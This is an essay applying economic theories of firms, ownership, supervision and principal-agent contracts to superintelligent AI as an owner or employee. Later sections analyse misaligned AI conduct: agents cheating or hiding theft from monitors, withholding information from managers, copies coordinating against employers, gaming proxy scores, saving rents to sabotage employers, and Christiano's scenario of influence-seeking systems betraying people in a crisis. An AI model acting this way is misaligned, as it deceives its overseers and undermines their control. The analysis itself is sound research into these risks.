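In 1983, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart tried to work out how a firm differs from a contract. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, recalls that they first thought the answer was authority over workers, but later decided it was ownership. No contract covers everything, so someone must have the right to decide what happens in the cases it leaves out. The owner of a machine can decide how people use it in those cases, and economists call this a residual control right. Hart developed the idea further with John Moore, and it became known as property-rights theory.

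In Hart's example, a power company builds a plant next to a coal mine and agrees to buy the mine's coal for many years. The contract doesn't specify how much ash the coal can contain. Ten years later, the mine's owner finds that coal with more ash is cheaper to dig, although it is more expensive for the plant to burn. The owner can demand a high price for going back to cleaner coal, because bringing coal from anywhere else would be expensive. Economists call this hold-up. A company that expects hold-up might avoid building next to the mine, even if that location would be cheapest. If the power company owned the mine, it could order the manager to dig cleaner coal and replace her if she refused. But a manager who used to own the mine would have less reason to look for better ways to run it, since she would need the company's permission to use them and might lose part of the gain.

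The same problem could arise for the medicine designer. Suppose it could spend 6 on learning the quirks of a laboratory's robots, which would make its work there worth 10 more. No court could tell how hard it had tried, so no contract could pay for the effort directly. If someone else owned the robots, the AI would have to bargain over the 10 after spending the 6. An even split would give it only 5, less than it spent, so it wouldn't make the effort. It would make the effort if it owned the robots and could keep the whole gain.

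Suppose the laboratory's human director could also improve the robots, spending 3 to add 5 in value. She won't do this for a half share of 2.5, but she will if she owns the robots. She and the AI can't both be the owner. The net gain is 10 - 6 = 4 if the AI owns the robots and 5 - 3 = 2 if the director does, so the AI should own them. If her improvement instead cost 8 and added 15, she still wouldn't make it for a half share, but the net gain from her ownership would be 7, so she should own them. Under the theory, the party whose effort matters most should own the assets when contracts can't cover that effort. Hart and Moore also concluded that assets should belong to whoever has indispensable skills.

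The contribution of superintelligent AI systems would usually matter most, so this seems a strong argument for letting them own things, but only if they are hard to replace. Hart points out that buying the mine wouldn't help the power plant much if only the current manager could run the mine, because she could demand a huge raise for obeying. She loses her leverage only because the plant can find another manager. A laboratory that could run a second copy of the medicine designer would be in an even better position than the plant.

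The theory also assumes that no employer can own a worker's skills. But an AI's skills are in its weights, which a company can own, along with the right to decide how to use them, so the AI might have no chance to bargain. Someone also has to pay to train the AI. If a developer expected it to leave with its weights as soon as it was finished, the developer would be in the same position as the power plant, with a large investment and no protection. Under the theory, this is a reason for the developer to own the AI.

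Whether the AI needs to own anything depends on what motivates its effort. People put in less effort when someone else will take part of the reward. Developers might train an AI to learn the robots' quirks regardless of who benefits, and ownership could then go entirely to whichever humans most need an incentive. Developers might also be able to log everything the AI does while learning, so that a contract could cover its effort. In either case, the AI would not need ownership as an incentive, which strengthens the case for employment.

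An AI that cared about malaria might have little interest in its share of the profit but a strong interest in which disease the robots worked on, a decision that residual control rights cover. It might put great effort into a laboratory it controlled, and much less into one whose owner could switch to baldness research next year. It would then value ownership for the control it provides, which a bonus couldn't replace.

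Even so, it would have to pay for the laboratory. Hart describes a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which a manager has plans for a company but no money, and an investor has money but cares only about profit. The investor may never get her money back if the manager has full control, but she may abandon plans that matter a great deal to the manager if she has full control herself. Under some assumptions, it is best for the manager to have control when the company's prospects are good and for the investor to take over when they are bad. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found a similar arrangement in real venture capital contracts, in which investors may gain control of the board if earnings fall below a set level. A medicine designer that started with no savings might therefore own its laboratory only if things went well.

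Not all economists accept property-rights theory. According to VoxEU, an economics website, Hart largely stopped using it in his later research because of an argument by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. They showed, roughly, that people who can foresee how much each outcome will be worth to them can often design a contract that works as well as a complete one, even if they can't describe the outcomes in advance. Such contracts are complicated, and people seldom write them. Superintelligent agents might find them much easier to write, and would then have less need to own the assets they worked with.

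### Watching the team

The American economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed in 1972 that firms exist because people working together are tempted to slack off. Suppose five chemists share the proceeds of a joint project equally. Each can make an effort that adds $10 to the total, but she would want at least $4 for making it. Her share of the $10 is only $2, so none of them makes the effort, and together they miss a net gain of $30. If a supervisor could get them all to work at a cost of $8, they would still gain $22.

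The supervisor might slack off too. Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach (2008) explain in *Monitoring in Teams* that Alchian and Demsetz proposed giving her a claim on whatever the business has left after paying everyone else. This would make her an entrepreneur, who would lose her own money if she let the workers slack.

But a team's need for a supervisor doesn't determine who should be in charge. The economics blog antidismal (2015) repeats an anecdote from the economist Steven Cheung about teams of men who pulled boats up a fast stretch of the Yangtze while an overseer whipped them. When an American passenger demanded that someone stop the cruelty, the captain told her that nothing could be done, because the men owned the right to pull boats there and had hired the overseer themselves. A team of AI systems could likewise hire a supervisor, human or artificial, and keep ownership of the business.

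Workers can also monitor each other. Grosse and colleagues had people try team production with no monitoring, with a central monitor and with peer monitoring. According to Bartling and colleagues' summary of a later version of the study, participants usually preferred peer monitoring. When it cost more than using a specialist, it often broke down, and groups began to move towards specialist monitoring.

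Slacking might not be a problem for AI. A chemist in the example slacks because her effort has a cost of 4 and her own share of the gain is only 2. If five copies of the medicine designer cared only about the total gain, each would compare the cost of 4 with the whole gain of 10 and make the effort without supervision. They would gain the full 30, because they wouldn't need to pay anyone 8 to watch them. They might still want a coordinator to stop them from running the same experiment twice, but the coordinator wouldn't need to own the business. Without slacking, Alchian and Demsetz's theory gives no reason to prefer an entrepreneur over a group of equals, or over a human owner who rarely checks on the work.

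Hadfield and Koh warn that the problem could also get worse. People may find advanced AI systems hard to understand and control, and AI agents might cheat in ways no human could detect. Other AI systems could be better than people at catching them. If so, Alchian and Demsetz's argument would favour an AI entrepreneur, since the supervisor has to be able to tell who is slacking and needs a reason to act. A human owner could instead train the supervising AI to be honest, but would have to trust it without being able to check.

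Alchian and Demsetz also denied that employers have any real authority. In a passage quoted in Essential Scholars' *Firms Exist to Solve Problems* (2023), they argue that an employer can only fire or sue a worker, just as a customer can only stop buying from a grocer or sue him. But antidismal (2009) points out that if you fire your secretary, you keep the office equipment, whereas a grocer you stop buying from keeps his shop. Bartling and colleagues add that a customer can't order the grocer to do something burdensome that he hadn't agreed to sell.

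The comparison with the grocer is weaker still for AI. A company that owns an AI can retrain it, copy it or turn it off, whereas a customer can't do any of these things to a grocer. Coase mentioned that a labour contract with no limits on the employer's power would be voluntary slavery, and cited a legal scholar who thought courts wouldn't enforce one. Economic theories of employment assume such limits. An AI without legal rights has no similar protection, so a theory about what workers will agree to may be little help in predicting how its owner will treat it.

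### Efficiency, profit and taste

An employer may also choose a less efficient arrangement. In the earlier example, the freelance chemist always asked for 10, so the company never made any profit from her tests. If it employed her, it might have to pay little more than her cost of 1. Raith shows that an employer can prefer employment for this reason even when it is less efficient than separate deals. A worker with enough savings could pay the employer to accept the more efficient arrangement, but Raith assumes that workers don't have the money. An AI with no property couldn't pay either, so its owner might keep it as an employee even if the total gain would be larger if it were independent.

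None of these theories explains what people enjoy. Coase briefly considered whether firms exist because some people like having a boss. He thought such people would accept lower pay to work under someone, and firms would arise naturally. But he decided this couldn't be very important, since people seemed to care far more about being their own master. He also considered whether firms exist because some people like giving orders, but then managers would have to pay for their positions, and in most cases they are paid instead. He admitted that some small shopkeepers were said to earn less than their assistants.

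He could set these tastes aside because employers in 1937 had to take workers as they were. AI developers might be able to train an AI to like being directed, and that taste could then matter a great deal. In the example with the dangerous painkiller, the fixed contract yields 3 and authority over both drugs yields -1, so employment would be the better choice if the AI valued being directed at more than 4. In the original example, authority yields 7.5 and the fixed contract yields 3, so the fixed contract would be the better choice if the AI valued its independence at more than 4.5.

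## Who becomes the entrepreneur and who the employee

Bargaining costs and the need for a supervisor may explain why a drug laboratory has a boss, but not who becomes the boss. Economists have sorted people into owners and employees by how far they trust their own judgement, how much risk they can stand, how well they manage others and how much they know. Their theories give less support than one might expect to the idea that a superintelligent AI would own the laboratory, even though it would presumably be the best manager and know the most.

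### Betting on one's own judgement

Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) describes an imaginary economy in which everyone has perfect knowledge. It might still have managers, but they would do routine work like other labourers. In a real economy, someone has to guess what customers will want, and people differ in how much they trust their own guesses. Knight thought the confident would in effect insure the timid by promising them a fixed income in return for whatever their work actually earned.

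People seldom guarantee the result of someone else's work unless they can direct that work, and Knight thought nobody would accept direction without such a guarantee. Control and risk therefore tend to go together. Knight observes later in the book that the lowest-paid workers bear almost no risk and have correspondingly little control.

Suppose most employers expect a chemist to add 60 to a laboratory's income, so the going wage is 60. An AI has worked out that each chemist would add 100 on its own projects. If it hires fifty chemists at 60, it makes a profit of 50 × 40 = 2,000, but only because other employers underestimate the chemists. If a second AI reaches the same forecast, the two will bid against each other until the wage is close to 100. Knight expected that even a few very able entrepreneurs would quickly compete most of the profit away if they could manage operations of almost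 any size and knew it.

An entrepreneur also needs to be able to pay the fixed wages they promise. Someone with good judgement but no money has to find a backer, and Knight says the backer commonly hires them as a manager, usually with some stake in the results. An AI that can't own property is in the same position. Knight adds in a footnote that a person without property could conceivably pledge future earnings, but that wouldn't help an AI whose developer already has the right to everything it earns.

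Knight thought true profit depends on nobody knowing exactly how good an entrepreneur's judgement is. A person makes a limited number of big business decisions in a lifetime, and luck affects all of them. Investors could test copies of an AI on thousands of decisions and learn that it is right, say, 70% of the time. This would help the AI find a backer. But rivals could run the same tests, and once everyone knew what its judgement was worth, its income would look more like rent on a reliable machine than profit. The tests might mislead, though, because, as Knight says, no two business situations are ever very alike.

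### Risk and savings

Kihlstrom and Laffont (1979), in *A General Equilibrium Entrepreneurial Theory of Firm Formation Based on Risk Aversion*, built a mathematical model in which attitudes to risk determine who becomes an entrepreneur. As Feng and Rauch (2015) explain in *The Impact of Entrepreneurial Risk Aversion on Wages in General Equilibrium*, everyone in the model has the same savings and could run the same kind of business, but some people dislike risk more than others. Those who dislike it least become owners and employ the rest.

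Suppose the wage is 50, and running a business means hiring two workers. The business is equally likely to take in 400 or nothing. The owner pays 100 in wages either way, so she gains 300 or loses 100. Her average gain is 100, twice the wage, so someone who cared only about the average would choose to own the business.

A more cautious person might not. Suppose she has savings of 100, and her satisfaction is the square root of her wealth, so each extra dollar matters less. If she starts the business, she ends up with 400 or nothing, and her average satisfaction is (20 + 0) / 2 = 10. She would get the same 10 by leaving her savings alone, so she prefers any paid job to the business. If she had savings of 600, the business would be worth as much to her as a guaranteed gain of about 85, and she would turn down the job.

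In the model, the wage adjusts until the number of jobs matches the number of people who want one. Feng and Rauch prove that if everybody becomes more cautious, the wage falls, because more people want jobs and the remaining owners hire fewer workers.

An AI's attitude to risk would depend on its goals and training. If the AI that designs medicines could save the same number of lives from malaria with every extra dollar, it would care only about its average profit and would be well suited to being the owner. If it had to pay for its computing every month or be switched off, it might be as cautious as the woman with savings of 100.

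Kihlstrom and Laffont assume that owners can hire only as many workers as they could pay if the business took in nothing. Under this assumption, even an AI willing to take risks couldn't hire anyone without savings.

The model also covers the case where everyone is identical. Suppose everyone in the example cares only about average income and has enough savings. At a wage of 50, they would all want to own a business. The wage would have to rise to about 67, where an owner's average income, 200 - 2 × 67, is also about 67. Nobody would then gain by switching roles, and one person in three would be an owner.

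Copies of one AI would be in this situation if each wanted income for itself. But if all the copies cared only about their total income, they would have no reason to offer each other fixed wages, because the owner's guarantee would only move a loss from one copy to another.

### Talent for managing

*On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (Lucas, 1978) proposed that people become managers or employees according to their talent for managing. *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings* (Rosen, 1982) added that talent matters most at the top, because a good decision there improves the work of everyone below. More talented managers therefore run disproportionately large firms and can earn very high incomes.

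Suppose a firm's output is 10 × the manager's talent × the square root of the number of workers. The square root means each additional worker adds less than the one before, perhaps because the manager has less attention to give each one. Each manager hires the number of workers that maximizes profit.

| Manager's talent | Workers hired at a wage of 5 | Profit at a wage of 5 | Workers hired at a wage of 10 | Profit at a wage of 10 |
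|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 40 |

When the wage is 5, a person with talent 2 earns four times as much by managing as by taking a job. If more talented managers arrive and bid the wage up to 10, she earns 10 either way, and any further rise would turn her into an employee even though her talent hasn't changed.

If everyone were a copy of an AI with talent 4, half the copies would be employees and the other half would manage one employee each, even though every copy is a far better manager than most of the people in the table. The wage would rise to 20, and managers would earn the same amount.

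### Passing hard problems up

In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) explains hierarchy by differences in knowledge. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass rare ones to a specialist, who doesn't have to spend time on easy ones. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that routine details "never get up to us".

The number of workers one specialist can help depends on how often they ask and how long each question takes:

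workers per specialist = 1 / (time per question × share of problems the workers can't solve)

If workers solve 80% of their problems and each question takes 0.1 of the specialist's time, one specialist can serve 1 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 50 workers. If better training lets them solve 90%, she can serve 100.

Suppose the specialist can solve 95% of all problems. If she and the fifty workers each worked alone, they would solve about 41 out of 51 problems. If she only answered the workers' questions, they would solve 47.5 out of 50. But if everyone could copy her knowledge at no cost, all 51 could work alone and solve about 48.5 out of 51, and she would have no questions to answer. If copying let every worker solve every problem, this reason for hierarchy would disappear.

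People can't copy knowledge like this, so they have to decide who will learn what. Klockmann, von Schenk and von Siemens (2021) tested this with groups in a laboratory. When production required diverse knowledge, the efficient arrangement was for one member to become the manager, learn the rare things and help the others. Most groups eventually found an efficient arrangement, but some settled on an inefficient one.

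An AI can copy knowledge cheaply, but using that knowledge may be expensive. Suppose a small model solves 80% of problems at $1 each, and a large one solves all of them at $10 each. Trying the small model first and passing on only the problems it can't solve costs an average of $1 + 0.2 × $10 = $3 per problem, compared with $10 for using the large model every time. A hierarchy of AI systems could therefore make sense even if its owner could copy the large model freely. The large model wouldn't be an entrepreneur, though, because it would solve the problems passed to it without owning anything or bearing any risk.

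### AI that works alone and AI that only assists

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to Garicano's model. All the AI agents have the same knowledge, and there are more of them than people could ever work with. In the paper, an AI is autonomous if it can do everything that a person with the same knowledge could do, and non-autonomous if it can only answer questions. The results depend on this distinction and on how the AI's knowledge compares with people's knowledge before AI arrived.

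| Type of AI | What firms use it for | What happens to people | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, with a worker's knowledge | Routine work, and sometimes answering questions | Some workers become specialists | The most knowledgeable, and sometimes the least |
| Autonomous, with a specialist's knowledge | Answering questions, and some routine work | Some specialists return to routine work | The most and the least knowledgeable |
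| Non-autonomous | Answering questions only | People do all the routine work | Mainly the least knowledgeable |

People with a middling level of knowledge can lose. Someone with exactly the same knowledge as an autonomous AI always loses, because firms can replace her with it.

An autonomous AI costs more to rent than one that can only assist people, because it could be solving problems alone. In one of Ide and Talamàs's examples, an AI can solve 85% of problems and needs half its time to answer a question. It could help two people who can't solve anything alone, and together they would solve 1.7 problems on average. If the AI is autonomous, a firm must pay 0.85 to rent it, since it could produce that much alone, and the two people get 0.425 each. If it can only assist, some of the computing power sits idle, so its price falls to zero and the two people get 0.85 each. But the economy produces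 less, because the idle computers could have been solving problems.

The most knowledgeable people prefer autonomous AI because it can work for them. In the earlier example, where each question takes 0.1 of a specialist's time, a human expert who can solve everything could supervise 50 AI agents that each solve 80% of problems. The firm would produce 50, pay 40 to rent the agents and have 10 left for her. If the agents could solve 99%, she could supervise 1,000, and the firm would produce 1,000, pay 990 and again have 10 left.

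At 100%, the agents would have no questions, so the expert could earn only 1, the same as the rent on one agent. Ide and Talamàs treat this case separately and find that the most knowledgeable people always lose from it. Their main results therefore describe an AI that still needs help from some people, which may not be true of a superintelligent one.

They link their results to some early evidence. Several studies of AI assistants, including one in customer support, found that the least skilled workers benefited most, as the model predicts for AI that only assists. Berger and colleagues found that after the release of ChatGPT, employers posted fewer advertisements for entry-level office jobs and more for executives. This shift fits the model's prediction for autonomous AI with a worker's knowledge, but employers may have had other reasons for it.

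In the model, the AI is not an entrepreneur in any of these cases. Firms own everything that people and AI agents produce, and compete until they make no profit. The rent on an AI agent goes to whoever owns the computing power. Many of the agents work alone, which Ide and Talamàs call independent production, but a firm still rents them and keeps their output. Ide and Talamàs also find that no firm would use AI agents both as workers and as specialists, since an agent couldn't solve any problem that an identical agent had failed to solve.

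### Who gets paid when AI is abundant

Ide and Talamàs mostly assume that there are more problems worth solving than people and AI agents can take on. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, asks what happens if there is more computing power than the available problems require. If AI is autonomous, computing power becomes free, and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs. Income goes mainly to whoever owns the opportunities to use the AI, such as a contract to treat a hospital's patients. If every job still needs a person, all the income goes to people.

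Garicano gives radiology as an example of a job that still needs a person. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 some AI models beat them on certain tests. Yet demand for radiologists and their wages were at record highs when Garicano wrote. He says this is because real cases vary too much, and legal liability matters too much, for hospitals to leave the work to a machine.

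In the essay, entrepreneurs turn a vague need into a task that an AI can attempt, by specifying the work, supplying the data and checking the result. Suppose an AI's work on a task is worth 0.8 on average. If preparing a task costs 0.3, entrepreneurs will keep creating tasks until computing power is scarce again. The price of a task will then be 0.3, and the owner of the computing power will receive the other 0.5. If preparing a task costs 0.9, nobody will create new ones, so the owners of existing tasks will receive the whole 0.8 and computing power will be free.

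If a superintelligent AI could prepare tasks for 0.1 each when everyone else needed 0.3, it could make 0.2 on each task it sold. But this advantage would last only until its rivals could do the same. If anyone could rent a copy of the AI, the price of a task would fall to 0.1, and customers and owners of computing power would get the benefit. Garicano's essay is a short theoretical argument, so it doesn't show how large these costs are or how quickly rivals would catch up.

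### Better at everything, and still an employee

Suppose the AI medicine designer is better than the laboratory's human director at both designing molecules and running the laboratory. Its designs are worth 100 a day and hers are worth 10, while its management would be worth 30 a day and hers is worth 25. Together they produce 125 a day if it designs and she manages, but only 40 if they swap. The AI has what economists call a comparative advantage in designing, so it should work under the director even though it is better at both jobs.

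A second copy of the AI could take over management. If computing power is scarce, the director should keep her job, because the copy could produce another 100 in designs instead. If computing power is plentiful and a copy costs only 2 a day to run, the laboratory gains 28 by letting the copy manage. The director's management is worth only 25, so she would lose her job even if she offered to work for nothing. She might still own the laboratory, since owners don't have to be good at any of the jobs in it.

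Two copies of the same AI are equally talented, so talent is no reason to make one the manager rather than the other. But one might have spent six months working with the laboratory's robots, have better tools, or be the only one with access to the bank account. Its experience with the robots may not remain an advantage for long if it can share what it has learned. Its access to the bank account could last much longer, but whoever granted that access could transfer it to the other copy.

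## Principal-agent theory when the agent is more capable than the principal

An AI that designs medicines better than anyone else in its laboratory is useful because it knows things its manager doesn't. For the same reason, the manager may not be able to tell whether the AI is doing its best. Principal-agent theory is about how much the principal loses, and the agent gains, from this ignorance.

### What hidden effort is worth

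Suppose a laboratory hires an agent to design a molecule. The molecule will work with probability 0.8 if the agent makes an effort, which costs it 2, and with probability 0.4 if it doesn't. The laboratory can see whether the molecule works but not how hard the agent tried. Pay can't be negative, so the laboratory can't fine the agent for failing and can only offer a bonus for success.

With a bonus of b, the agent can expect 0.8b - 2 if it makes the effort and 0.4b if it doesn't, so it will make the effort only if the bonus is at least 5. Its expected pay is then 0.8 × 5 = 4, which is 2 more than it needs to compensate for the effort. This extra 2 is an agency rent, the amount above its minimum acceptable pay that an agent gets because the principal can't fully observe or control it. If the laboratory could watch the agent work, it could pay exactly 2.

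The agent could also expect 2 from doing nothing, since 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the laboratory has to make effort at least as attractive as that. In general:

rent = cost of effort × q / (p - q)

Here p is the chance of success with effort and q is the chance without it. A more capable agent might succeed more often without trying, which raises the rent, or might find effort less burdensome, which lowers it.

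| Agent | Cost of effort | Success without effort | Bonus needed | Expected pay | Rent | Effort is worth buying if success is worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Succeeds often without trying | 2 | 0.7 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 160 |
| Finds effort cheap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

An AI that succeeds 70% of the time without trying is hard to motivate, because the laboratory can infer little about its effort from its results. If a working molecule is worth less than 160, the laboratory is better off offering no bonus and accepting the 70% success rate, and the AI gets no rent.

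Competition between agents might not remove the rent. In the original example, a rival could offer to do the job for a bonus of 4. The laboratory should refuse, because the rival would expect more from idling (1.6) than from making the effort (1.2). If agents had savings, they could compete by paying up to 2 in advance for the job, and the rent would disappear.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a more drastic solution, selling the whole project to the agent. Suppose a working molecule is worth 20. A laboratory that pays the bonus of 5 can expect 16 - 4 = 12. If the laboratory instead charges the agent 14 in advance and lets it keep the 20 from a working molecule, the agent will make the effort, because it can expect 16 - 2 = 14 from trying and only 8 from idling. The laboratory gets 14 for certain, and the agent becomes an entrepreneur.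 But this works only if the agent has 14 to spend and doesn't mind risking it, which rules out an AI that can't own property.

A rent gives an agent a reason to stay in its job, since it would lose the rent by leaving. The rent could also fund its later departure. If an AI could save its rents and needed 1,000 to buy its own computing power, it would have to complete 5,000 tasks at a rent of 0.2 per task, 500 at a rent of 2, or 72 at a rent of 14.

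### Inspection, and who keeps the rent

A principal can reduce the rent by monitoring the agent. If the laboratory reads the AI's logs, catches idleness half the time and then withholds the bonus, the AI's expected bonus from idling falls to 0.2b. A bonus of 3.33 is then enough to make the AI work, and the rent falls from 2 to 0.67.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies buyers who can pay to test the AI work they receive. If a buyer can afford an inspection that reveals which model did the work, the problem of hidden effort disappears. Better tests usually reduce the agent's gains, but the agent sometimes benefits from inspection. In one experiment, the most expensive model was worth buying only if the buyer could inspect its work, so inspection let the seller earn a rent on it.

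The agent in that paper is the company that supplies the model. If a laboratory leases the medicine-designing AI from its developer, any rent in money likewise goes to the developer. The AI could collect a rent only in a form it can use, such as spare computing time or a say in which disease it works on.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses an agent that secretly chooses which language model to use and how much computing to spend, in return for a share of the value produced. Suppose a small model produces work worth 4 at a cost of 1, and a large one produces work worth 10 at a cost of 4. The agent will choose the large model only if its share is at least half. With a half share, the principal keeps 5 and the agent makes a profit of 1. With a quarter share, the agent uses the small model and breaks even, and the principal keeps only 3, so the principal does better by leaving the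 agent a rent.

The paper derives a threshold of this kind and fits its model to six pairs of publicly available language models. Simulated principals and agents that used simple learning rules ended up close to the predicted contracts. But the researchers gave the simulated agents their payoffs, so the simulation doesn't show that a language model would want the money.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) claims that incentive pay doesn't work on AI agents at all. The remaining remedies are to monitor their actions and build in limits on what they can do. If a laboratory lets an AI take more actions without review, it saves on monitoring but loses more from bad decisions.

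Employers can also compare one human worker's results with another's. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents' errors may be more correlated than people's. If two copies of the medicine designer both report that a molecule is safe, the second report may add very little evidence.

### Deciding without the right to decide

An employer who can't judge an agent's work may also lose control over what work it does. The model of rubber-stamping bosses mentioned earlier comes from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In the model, a principal and an agent each investigate some possible projects, and each learns either everything about them or nothing. If the principal learns everything, she picks her favourite. Otherwise she accepts the agent's proposal.

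Suppose only the laboratory's manager has the right to decide, but the manager is informed 10% of the time and the AI is informed 90% of the time. The manager's own judgment determines the project in 10% of cases and the AI's does in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the AI directs most of the laboratory's research. In the other 9%, neither knows enough to choose a project.

The manager's formal authority is still worth something to her. Suppose she is informed 10% of the time and the AI 90% of the time, and that her favourite project is worth 10 to her and the AI's is worth 6 on average. If she keeps the final say, she can expect 0.1 × 10 + 0.81 × 6 = 5.86. If she gives it to the AI, she can expect 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 5.5. But if she were informed only 1% of the time and the AI always were, she could expect 6.04 by keeping the final say and 6 by giving it up. As the AI's advantage grows, she loses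 less by giving up the final say and the AI gains less by getting it. A superintelligent employee might therefore care little about the formal right to choose its projects. It could still care a great deal about the employer's power to retrain it or switch it off, which the model leaves out.

In the model, agents put less effort into investigating projects when the principal is likely to overrule them. A principal can therefore gain from being too busy to interfere, or from handing over formal authority. This matters less if developers can train an AI to investigate thoroughly whether or not anyone will overrule it.

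The AI's real authority also depends on the manager trusting it somewhat. Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent's favourite project is worth something to the principal. If the AI's favourite project were worth 10 to the manager with probability 0.6 and -20 with probability 0.4, its average value to her would be -2, and she should reject any proposal she couldn't check.

A capable subordinate may also have a reason to keep its manager ignorant. Suppose an AI could tell its manager where to look for good projects. If she found one, she would choose her own favourite, which the AI might like less than its own. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate shares such information only if the value it gets from the manager's favourite, as a fraction of the value it gets from its own, exceeds its chance of being informed about the projects. An AI that is informed half the time will share if it likes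 her favourite more than half as much as its own, but one that is informed 95% of the time will share only if it likes her favourite more than 95% as much.

An agent with formal authority does not need to hide information to avoid being overruled. When the two sides disagree substantially, the principal may learn more from an independent agent than from a subordinate. An employer who wants frank advice from a superintelligent AI might have to give up the right to overrule it, and would then depend on the AI choosing well.

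### Do smarter agents cause worse failures?

These models don't do much to show whether handing work to very capable agents could leave people worse off overall. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how it could, with people gradually losing the ability to steer society. Machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure. A campaign can test thousands of ways to persuade a voter to support a candidate, but it can't find out by trial and error whether electing her would help create the society the voter wants. Companies might use AI to raise measured profits by manipulating customers, and investors might have advisers who mislead them into thinking they are having an impact.

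In the second part of Christiano's scenario, some AI systems seek influence and do well on whatever test people set them. They behave well until a crisis, when an automated corporation might take the money and run. By then, people might not be able to recover from many systems failing at once.

The economist Robin Hanson objected, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, that economists had never found agency failures on this scale. He expects rents and losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If every amount in the laboratory example doubled, the agent's rent would rise from 2 to 4, but the laboratory's expected profit would also double, from 12 to 24. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest rents. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers would be worse off with cleverer ones.

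Hanson separates this from the possibility that useful AI systems could earn wages, save them and eventually own most of the world's capital. That could happen even if every AI did exactly what its employer wanted, but only if AI systems could keep their earnings.

He also lists conditions that make agency problems worse, including hidden actions, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. A laboratory can replace one copy of the AI medicine designer with another, but the copies might find it easier than human chemists to coordinate against their employer.

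Stuart Armstrong's reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, uses historical examples of child monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne to his protector, Richard III, who probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, lasted 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong argues that economists study agents in places where courts or rivals punish serious betrayal, and that Hanson's limit on agency failures depends on such institutions.

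Extending the laboratory example shows why punishment matters. Suppose the AI can steal the 20 that a molecule is worth, but will lose future rents worth 100 if the laboratory catches it. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, stealing is worth 0.5 × 20 - 0.5 × 100 = -40, so the AI does better by working honestly for its rent of 2. If the chance is only 5%, stealing is worth 0.95 × 20 - 0.05 × 100 = 14, which is more than the rent. An AI that is good at hiding theft could therefore be a much worse employee than one that is only good at chemistry.

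Commenters pointed out that Armstrong had chosen cases that ended badly. To show that a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, he would need to show that advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones. Hanson's evidence is also incomplete. If economists have never modelled agents cleverer than their principals, it isn't surprising that they haven't found such agents to be a problem.

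In a later discussion, Hanson said that models with perfectly rational agents and less rational principals existed and didn't show huge extra rents. When a reader asked which models he meant, Hanson replied with a link to a general literature search and then with three papers. The reader found that in all three, either the agent was the less rational party or both parties had the same limits. Hanson did not identify the models he had in mind.

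For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson searched the literature and consulted several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They also found that results depend heavily on assumptions, so a conclusion about one kind of job may not apply to another. Most models assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Because of the second assumption, these models can't show whether a superintelligent AI would do something harmful that nobody had thought of.

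Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents, and he said it didn't. AI systems could collect ordinary rents for years and use them to gain a growing share of influence. Principal-agent theory can help estimate how much rent an AI would collect, but not how the AI would use it. If the medicine designer saved its bonuses and spent them on sabotaging its employer, the bonuses would be an agency rent but the damage would not. Hanson's objection therefore doesn't rule out Christiano's scenario, though the theory doesn't show that the scenario is likely either.

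Unlike *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Carlier and Davidson think something could replace wages for an AI, such as computing power for its own purposes. This seems plausible for an AI with plans beyond its current task, but one that stops when the task is done would have no use for the reward.

### Newer models of AI agents

Economists and computer scientists have since written more models of AI agents, but the agent in them is not always the more capable party. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal is right about how the world works and the agent is mistaken. If a manager supervised a superintelligent AI, the manager would usually be the mistaken one.

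Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an economy where firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent values its firm's profit but also a "proxy score", which it can raise by, for example, passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The owner keeps formal authority but can't reverse what the agent has already done with the computing power.

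Suppose an hour of useful computing adds 2 to profit, while the agent values the next hour spent on its score at 10 / (1 + hours already spent). It will divert 4 hours to its score. If agents throughout the economy do the same, firms will have less use for human workers, wages will fall and each remaining hour of useful computing will become more profitable. If an hour then adds 2.5 to profit, the agent will divert only 3 hours. Pinter calls this effect price discipline. It works only because the agent cares about profit, and workers pay for it through lower wages.

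Diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that reduces every firm's income but leaves the agents' scores unaffected. Pinter cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example of one firm's agents harming another firm. If this risk reduces the expected value of a useful hour from 2 to 1.6, the agent will divert 5.25 hours, which makes a disaster even more likely. Pinter finds that such an economy can have one stable outcome with little diversion and another with a lot. He asked AI models to suggest realistic numbers, and their main estimates implied little diversion. This is weak evidence because the estimates are guesses by the kind of system he is studying.

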